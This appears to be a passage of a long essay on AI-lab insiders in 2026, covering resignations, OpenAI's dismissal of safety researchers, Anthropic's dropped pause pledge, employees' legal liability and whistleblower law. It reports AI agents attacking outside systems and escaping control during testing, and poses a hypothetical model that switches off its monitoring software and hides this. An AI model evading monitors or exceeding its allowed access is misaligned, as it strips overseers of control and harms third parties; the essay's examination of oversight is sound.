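### Resignations with and without a response

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. He wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so the company had no specific request to act on.

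Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI, was more specific. She wrote in The New York Times that people had confided their medical fears and private beliefs to ChatGPT, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, along with independent oversight of how the company uses the data. OpenAI had started testing advertisements that week and continued. Both resignations got a lot of press coverage, but neither is known to have changed a decision.

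Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew a much larger response. His colleagues replied publicly, he testified at a hearing in New York, and the chief executives changed what they were saying soon after he resigned. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing after he left. Altman made his promise about evaluators on 12 September, within days of Coxon's announcement.

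Coxon did not cause all of this alone. Members of Congress had been pressing both companies for a month, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Representative Casar of Texas and dozens of colleagues first demanded more information about the break-ins on 10 August. OpenAI had already said in July that it agreed with potentially pacing development.

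Coxon was himself reacting to the break-ins. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Coxon called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He resigned days later. The public had just seen AI agents get out of control, and he could tell them what the people who build such agents feared. Sharma had given his warning five months before any such incident. This timing may explain the difference in the response as well as anything Coxon wrote, though it also helped that Coxon said plainly that the technology might kill everyone.

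He had asked for government action or a joint slowdown, and so far he has mostly got hearings, statements and promises. Anthropic has kept at least part of one of those promises. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, but it told its own employees not to share some information with them, including the internal design of its models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

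On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had spent months trying to protect people's ability to supervise AI models by reading their reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a reader can catch a model that is planning something it should not. This only works while models do most of their reasoning in writing, and some newer designs would let them reason for longer and write down less.

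In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies should agree to avoid such designs. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had permission to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. Korbak told his managers he feared METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

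On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the staff found that the researchers' chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app, had been set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

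OpenAI says the fired employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a memo quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an OpenAI research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said each employee had broken the rules more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal use was not the only reason for the firings.

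The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong, and they report hearing different reasons. Korbak says managers objected to how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she was given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

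In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the story in The Information damaged their own campaign, so they had no motive to leak it. That is a fair point about the leak, but OpenAI could still have had grounds to dismiss people for handling secrets carelessly. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute, and their absence supports neither side's account. OpenAI is best placed to clear up the rest by saying which rule each person broke and when. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether it punished dissent or enforced a rule it would have applied to anyone.

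OpenAI had faced the same accusation before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he was fired largely because he had sent the board a memo about weak security, which OpenAI denied.

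Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but after the dismissals anyone who works with outside evaluators would want to know what is allowed. Newsbeast's *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI* reports that another researcher, David Robinson, resigned from OpenAI in the same week and accused it of inadequately assessing and managing the risks of its models.

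### What followed the dismissals

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. The company said it strongly agreed. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

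Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but shows how far they fall short of employee-level access. The evaluator Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. The evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three researchers regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI presents it as a first phase, so the later agreements will show who is right.

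Politicians have taken up the dismissals too. On 29 October, the twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and sent him eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attacks by its agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also supports the state's case by quoting current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

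The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and a judgment on them would not settle why the three researchers lost their jobs. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on that question, and none of the three is known to have sued.

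### The pledge that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic should be the easiest place for safety-minded staff to hold a company to a promise that hurts its business. Its founders had left OpenAI over that company's direction, and many of its employees joined because they were worried about the danger of AI. In 2023 Anthropic also promised in writing that if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, it would pause until the measures caught up.

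Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, two weeks after Sharma resigned. Semafor reported that under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work.

Some of the worried employees did not want to save the promise, which complicates the criticism that it disappeared as soon as it might have become burdensome and that they could not save it. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the risks of AI for years before he joined Anthropic, publicly defended the change. Its supporters relied on the race defence and also thought the company was more likely to keep less demanding promises. Anthropic did pause some evaluations and training after the break-ins later that year, although the old promise no longer required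 it to.

Even on this kinder account, the episode weakens a researcher's case for staying if it rests on trusting the staff to make the company keep its promises. Her colleagues may be sincere and influential and still come to agree, one reasonable argument at a time, that a promise should change. They may be right about the race, but members of the public who had relied on the promise still lost it.

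### Which methods worked

| Case | Who took part | What they asked for | What the company did | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | One team at OpenAI | A fifth of computing power | Promised it, reportedly gave far less | Team closed within a year |
| Warnings about monitoring, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees | Better monitoring of models in tests | Put speed first, then built monitors after the break-in | Too early to say |
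| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 3,000 Google staff | An end to the contract and to work on warfare | Let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons | Ban removed in 2025 |
| Altman's return, 2023 | About 95% of OpenAI staff | Altman back, board out | Reinstated him and replaced most of the board | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,134 people at launch | US support for tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it | Request still open |
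| Exit agreements, 2024 | Kokotajlo, then other former staff | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | Dropped the restriction | Apparently yes |
| Hitzig, 2026 | One person | Other funding, oversight of data | Continued its advertising tests | No known change |
| Coxon, 2026 | One person | Government action or a joint slowdown | Both chief executives promised outside evaluators | Partly kept |
| Letter after the dismissals, 2026 | Three former OpenAI staff | Outside evaluators, models people can monitor, clear rules | Agreed, then signed limited agreements | Too early to say |

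The results of dissent have depended on more than the number of people involved. Kokotajlo achieved more by himself than the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* have so far, because OpenAI could grant his request immediately and would have looked bad if it had refused. The staff who brought Altman back had both large numbers and a threat that the board believed.

Concessions that limited what a company could build or sell have not lasted as well as the rules staff have won about who runs the company and what people may say after they leave. OpenAI's promise of computing power, Google's ban on weapons and Anthropic's promise to pause all became harder to keep as competition increased, and all three are gone. An insider who fears a catastrophe needs limits on what the company builds or sells, and this record gives her little reason to expect that she can get them by persuasion alone. The pauses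 of 2026 did restrict the work itself, but they happened only because of break-ins at other organisations.

### Successes that nobody hears about

This record is biased toward people who resigned in protest and told the newspapers, because people who win an argument inside a company usually do not publicize it. A researcher who persuades her manager to test a model for another week has signed a confidentiality agreement, and she would lose the manager's trust by boasting about it. The company also has reason to stay silent, because announcing that an employee stopped a dangerous release would mean admitting that it nearly released the model.

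So there are probably more successes than the table shows, perhaps many more small ones, but the record also misses failures. The public knows about the two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring because the attack happened and reporters went looking for the cause. If managers ignored a similar warning about a test that happened to go well, nobody would have written about it. Unreported cases therefore can't simply be counted as evidence for staying.

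Companies have a motive to publish some successes, because showing that their safety staff have real power helps them with recruits and regulators. They could describe a decision that changed without revealing secrets. They rarely do, which is a modest reason to doubt that large reversals are common, but it is weak evidence about small ones.

Korbak's work with METR suggests what a hidden success may look like. He argued for giving METR more access than his managers wanted to, and METR got enough to publish a report that alarmed the public and helped persuade Coxon to resign. Someone outside the company could not have done his part. Most people learned of it only after OpenAI fired him.

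## When an employee can be liable in law

An insider can share moral responsibility for what her company does without having broken any law. Kutz would hold her accountable for joining the project, but training a powerful model is legal, and so is working for a company that takes lawful risks, even if she thinks the risks are outrageous. A court can hold her liable only if the law recognises a wrong and her own act or failure to act connects her to it.

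The law can also be harsher than the moral judgement. An employee who contributed almost nothing to the danger can go to prison for signing one false document. Most of the law discussed here is American because most frontier AI companies are American.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm for which courts award compensation. Employees are personally liable for harm they cause through their own carelessness at work, and their employer is usually liable as well. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the company, but will normally sue the company because it has the money and the insurance. The driver is not liable for accidents that other drivers cause.

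The employee most exposed to liability for the break-ins of 2026 would be whoever left a test machine connected to the internet. Even that employee would have a decent defence, because Hugging Face would have to show that he personally owed it a duty of care. American courts are reluctant to find such a duty when a stranger's carelessness has cost someone money without injuring anybody or damaging property. A pretraining researcher is less directly connected to the harm, and nobody can claim damages for a risk that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

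In California, employers must cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. This includes losses from following unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An employee who writes a memo calling an instruction illegal and then follows it could therefore lose this protection, while a colleague who never questioned whether the instruction was legal would keep it.

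### Helping with someone else's offence

Aiding and abetting is the legal form of complicity. American federal law punishes a person who helps with a crime as if he had committed it himself. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a marijuana deal that ended in gunfire. Prosecutors said that Justus Rosemond had either fired the gun or helped whoever did. The Court held that an accomplice need only help with one part of a crime but must intend the whole crime. To be guilty as an accomplice, Rosemond therefore had to know about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away.

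An insider who knowingly helps with a crime shows intent by doing so, even if they hated taking part. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it makes no difference whether the accomplice takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding." The military tribunals at Nuremberg had said much the same about people who inwardly disapproved of the crimes they took part in.

An employee is protected because there is usually no crime for her to help with. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access to someone else's computer. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended the break-ins, and prosecutors can't charge a model. But if managers ran a test knowing that the agents would attack strangers' systems, an engineer who also knew this and set up the test anyway could be guilty along with them.

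Victims can also sue people who help with a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people murdered by an Islamic State gunman at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, arguing that the companies had let the group recruit on their sites. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a defendant must have knowingly given substantial assistance, which it summed up as conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else and then failed to remove the group, and their connection to the attack was remote.

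The Court relied on an older case about Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, kept his accounts and typed letters to buyers of the stolen goods. After Welch killed a doctor during a burglary, a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, although she was not there and had not planned it. She had helped him for years and must have known that the money came from crime.

A researcher's work on a model is much closer to Hamilton's bookkeeping than to Twitter's neglect, because she does it deliberately, for one enterprise, over a long period. *Taamneh* would be little help to her if the enterprise were unlawful. But running an AI company, unlike burglary, is lawful, so she could be liable only if she knew about a particular wrong within it.

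### Managers with the power to prevent a violation

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found signs of rodents again when they returned. Park said he had passed the problem to capable subordinates. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he intended the violation. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

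This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, applies to laws that protect the public from dangers such as contaminated food. It does not make executives guilty of everything their companies do, and no American AI law yet creates an offence of this kind. If Congress created one, the people at risk of prosecution would be those who can stop a release or a training run.

An alignment researcher with no say over releases would probably fall outside the doctrine. If she gained the veto over releases that she wanted, she would fall within the doctrine and would have to use that veto. Recording an objection would help her only if someone else had the power to overrule her.

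### International crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It does not make building a dangerous model a crime. The treaty could apply to an AI employee if, for example, her company supplied a targeting system to an army that used it to massacre civilians.

Article 25(3) sets out how a person can take part in such a crime. Under paragraph (c), someone who supplies the means is guilty only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so wanting the sale is not enough. Paragraph (d) also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if they know that the group intends to commit it. An engineer who kept adjusting the software after learning what the army was doing would be at greater risk of liability under paragraph (d)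 than under (c).

Under Article 33, an order excuses a war crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A software engineer would struggle to show that she was legally obliged to obey, since she can resign.

The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could prosecute an engineer but not her company. The United States has not joined the court, but the court can try Americans for crimes committed on the territory of a member state.

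### What usually sends an engineer to prison

James Liang was an engineer who had worked for Volkswagen since 1983. Around 2006, he and his colleagues realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American pollution limits and still satisfy customers. They used software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the car's pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 such cars in the United States. Liang was not an executive and had not invented the scheme.

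Liang also helped deceive the regulators. He took part in meetings where Volkswagen sought their approval, and when they later noticed that the cars were much dirtier on the road than in tests, he helped hide the cause from them. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with the investigation. His lawyer said he had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, more than prosecutors had asked for.

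An engine that pollutes too much is only a commercial failure if its makers admit it, but these makers committed a crime by hiding it. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was also convicted for concealment. Hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016, while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements not to disclose what they had done. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation.

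Prosecutors still have to prove what the employee knew. Federal prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, of misleading aviation regulators about a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change to the system. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

### Who bears the duties in current AI law

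The laws written for frontier AI put nearly all their duties and penalties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

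The penalties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A pretraining researcher therefore doesn't face them, even though the text defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which might seem to cover her if read literally. The fines aren't much of a threat to the companies either. Legislators had first proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

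New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same model. It bans the same false statements and again penalizes large developers, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximums were $10 million and $30 million before legislators amended the law in 2026. The amending text from the New York State Assembly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations and leaves a developer free to argue that another person was responsible for a harm. A company could in principle blame one of its own engineers, but this would seldom help, because employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work.

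Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It places similar requirements on developers and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, and not on the provider's employees. Providers can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the authorities misleading information.

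This arrangement is defensible, since the company makes the decisions and collects the revenue. Fining one researcher would also do little to change a training run that costs billions. But a million-dollar fine is trivial for a company of this size, and a person who might go to prison would probably take the law more seriously.

### Proposals and investigations in 2026

No bill, investigation or lawsuit of 2026 is publicly known to target ordinary research staff. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An executive who ignored such an order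 would be in a far worse legal position than a researcher who had only worked on the model. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. The package it belongs to would also replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

Other proposals are aimed at companies, as is California's suit against OpenAI over the break-ins. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would have an outside verifier check each large developer every year, including whether its statements to the public and to officials match the verifier's findings. The penalties would still fall on the developer, but false statements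 would be much easier to discover, and people would then ask which employees wrote them.

Investigators will soon question more people at AI companies. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The companies are the targets, but employees will give much of the testimony, and anyone who knowingly lies to a congressional investigation personally commits a crime.

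### What protects people who report danger

A whistleblower protection law must define who may speak, about what, and to whom. The laws and proposals that matter most to AI staff differ greatly on these points.

| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | Other staff and contractors; reports to journalists or outside researchers |
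| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees; contractors in at least one version | Serious dangers, security flaws and breaches of federal law | Cash rewards |
| New York City bills (proposed) | Employees and some contractors; for rewards, anyone who complains | Serious threats to public health or safety; breaches of city AI rules | Rewards for reporting breaches of state or federal law |

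SB 53 protects an alignment researcher who tests models. If she has reasonable cause for a report, her company may not punish her for it or use a contract to keep her silent. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or her managers. If she sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who reports through it a monthly update on what they have done in response.

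A pretraining researcher probably isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53. California's older whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of law to the government, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law. An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of people staff may tell. This gap matters to anyone in the position of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October.

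The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the law protects safety disclosures only above this threshold. The paper overlooks the law's separate protection for reports that a developer has broken the Act, but it is right that the law leaves out many serious warnings. For example, an employee who predicted that a model would escape from its test and get into one company's servers might have been describing damage far below $1 billion.

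The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no whistleblower section, according to its contents list. New York's general employment law partly makes up for this by protecting private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and her co-authors identify New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

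The EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more people than SB 53, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But an employee in Paris who thinks a fully compliant model could kill everyone has no breach to report. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are outside the EU, though British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

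The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help American insiders most, because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500 says the bill covers independent contractors, whereas Sayidali and colleagues say this coverage was added in a version attached to the annual defence bill. They also note that both versions would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

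A New York City bill sponsored by Council Speaker Julie Menin would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovers, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* puts the share at 25 per cent and reports that another bill in the package would set fines of up to $25,000 for each violation. A whistleblower would therefore receive at most $6,250 per violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Unless violations ran into the hundreds, the reward would hardly affect a well-paid researcher's decision, though it might encourage a contractor on an ordinary wage. The bills were not yet law in early October.

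### Signing a false safety statement

Suppose an alignment researcher in San Francisco helps test a model before its release. During a test of its hacking skills, the model switches off the software that monitors it and hides what it has done. Nobody reports this outside the team. The researcher's manager then drafts the safety report that SB 53 requires. In the draft, the manager writes that testing found no attempt to evade control, and he asks the researcher to sign the assessment it is based on. The researcher signs because he wants to be trusted with the next model.

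He has probably committed no offence until he signs. An employee generally has no legal duty to tell the authorities about his company's failures. SB 53 puts the duty to report incidents on the developer and defines those incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving the company to get round its monitoring counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. This test was meant to measure hacking, so the company may well have had to report the failure.

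Publishing the report exposes the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. Its executives could say that they believed the researcher, but the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, and his manager may have known as well. SB 53 sets no penalty for the researcher himself.

His own liability depends largely on where the statement goes. If he knows that it will go to a federal agency, and the falsehood could affect the agency's decision, he faces up to five years in prison for a knowing and wilful false statement. In New York, it is a crime to submit a document to a public office for filing while knowing that it is false. If the company uses the statement to sell shares, he could be liable for fraud on investors. If it only appears on a website and nobody relies on it, he may never be held liable. In each case, his knowledge of the failure hurts him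 most, and the test logs would probably prove that he knew.

He can't rely on his manager's instruction, and he can't easily argue that he lied to prevent something worse. American courts that allow a defence of necessity generally require an immediate harm and no lawful way of avoiding it. Testing models for such failures makes him a covered employee under SB 53, so he had a lawful alternative, which was to take the test results to the attorney general.

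He could also have refused to sign. California's older whistleblower law forbids employers to punish any employee, whatever his job, for refusing to take part in breaking the law. If he signs and later reports the failure, SB 53 protects him from being fired for the report but gives him no immunity for signing.

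## Conditions for staying and reasons to leave

The San Francisco researcher had a legal right to refuse to sign the false assessment, but no statute settled whether he should take the job or when he should leave it. An insider has to set her own conditions for joining and leaving. She should set them before she joins, because pay, loyalty and the wish to keep a say in decisions will start to influence her judgment once she is there. The conditions should also be clear enough that a friend outside the company could tell whether she is keeping them.

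### Choosing the job

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), last substantially revised in August 2024, recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and the design of release policies. It advises readers to avoid nearly all the others, including sales, fundraising and HR, unless they think very highly of the company's leadership, because most jobs mainly help the company succeed, which leaves everyone less time to deal with AI's dangers. Among technical jobs, it considers building larger models the most harmful and work done after pretraining less so. That distinction became harder to defend a month after the revision, when OpenAI released o1, which showed how much ability a company can add by reinforcement learning after pretraining.

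A researcher hired for safety can also end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles, and it tells employees to watch for the same thing after they join. An applicant can ask which teams used her predecessor's results, and write down how much of her time she expects to spend making models more capable. At each review, she can then compare that estimate with her calendar. An outsider can learn something about her work from her publications, but a former team member will know more.

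80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Its advice doesn't read like recruitment material, but given these ties, someone with an offer from a frontier AI company should also consult a person who opposes anyone taking such a job.

### Limits written in advance

Before her first day, the insider should write down what the company must not do while she works there. Each limit has to describe an event that she and an outsider would both recognise. For example, she could commit to leaving if managers release a model against the written advice of the team that tested it. A commitment to leave if the company "stops taking safety seriously" would never force a decision, because seriousness can fade gradually.

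Karnofsky has shown how hard this is. Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an interviewer asked him what level of ability in a model should make the company stop. Speaking only for himself, he answered that ability alone would not decide it. He would want no part in an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were ambiguous, he would ask whether a pause would persuade other companies and governments or merely get Anthropic laughed at. His answer is sensible, but a company is most likely to get ambiguous signs, and he leaves that case entirely to judgement at the time. An employee can address some of this by setting limits on how managers decide, such as who has to see the test results and whether the company publishes them.

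A researcher should also write down what evidence would show that her own plan has failed. If she joins to build a monitor for dangerous behaviour, and the company releases two major models without using it, the plan isn't working. If the product teams have adopted her method to make the model sell better, the plan may be doing harm. A plan just to be present when decisions are made has no such test, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

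Written limits fail when their author loosens them just as they are about to apply. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in this way, with the support of worried employees who had reasons for the change. To guard against this, an insider can give a dated copy of their own limits to someone who owns no shares in the company, and agree to change them only at a scheduled review and after explaining the change to that person.

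She could publish the limits. The blogger lovkush suggested this at a house party to an Anthropic researcher who worked on making models more capable. The researcher thought it would become a checkbox exercise in which people copied a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then proposed that researchers state every six months that they had reflected on the risks and decided to stay or leave, and finally proposed a private conversation with an outsider instead. lovkush admits the memory is shaky, but the objection is good whoever made it. Vague statements would be worthless, but a limit that names a particular decision is harder to copy, and readers could hold the researcher to it. The private conversation would probably be franker, though the public would learn nothing from it.

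### Pay and shares

Frontier AI companies pay partly in shares that employees earn gradually, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason. Shares can also distort researchers' work. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million in shares and has to decide whether a test result is worrying. If calling it worrying led to a delay that cut the company's value by 5 per cent, she would lose $200,000.

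Some employees think the danger of financial bias is exaggerated. One who holds Anthropic shares wrote in an online discussion that they hardly thought about the shares' value when arguing for things that would cost the company money, and that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know were stronger sources of bias. Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both points seem right, so selling the shares would help, but the insider would still have the same friends and the same wish to be liked.

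Pledging shares to charity does less to remove a researcher's financial conflict of interest than it appears to. The researcher still has a reason to want the share price to rise, and because that reason is unselfish, it is easier to act on without embarrassment.

One argument against expecting safety staff to refuse shares is that, if only they took the pay cut, some able researchers would choose capability work instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash. Until it does, an insider can keep enough savings to live without a salary for a year or two and sell shares on a fixed schedule where the rules allow. She can also tell her outside reader when the next large batch of shares is due, so that the reader can consider whether it may be influencing her decision to stay.

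After giving up his Anthropic shares, Jacob Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could therefore more easily answer people who thought talk of extinction was marketing.

### A published set of conditions

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he published his terms for doing so. They are unusually detailed, and outsiders can check some of them.

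| Condition | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic approves only what he writes about his work there; on other subjects he writes freely and speaks for himself | Whether he keeps publishing, and whether he criticises the company | What he decides not to write |
| He can afford to leave, and to see his shares lose value | Nothing, unless he publishes his finances | His savings, spending and shareholdings |
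| He need not defend Anthropic, nor object whenever he disagrees | Whether he defends conduct he used to criticise | Why he is silent on a particular matter |
| He stays in contact with people who hold different views about AI | A little, from his public discussions | Whose opinion he trusts |
| He will admit it and leave if he concludes that the job is a mistake | Whether he leaves | What would lead him to that conclusion |

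The agreement on writing is the strongest of these, because he settled it before starting, while he could still turn the job down. He also wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wants. Still, he keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI, and he admits that social pressure can restrict a person even without a rule.

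His finances are the hardest to check. When a commenter pressed him about the conflict of interest, he said he would accept the shares for now, mentioning donations, security and his family, and might give them up later. He was candid about this, but readers have to take his word for the rest.

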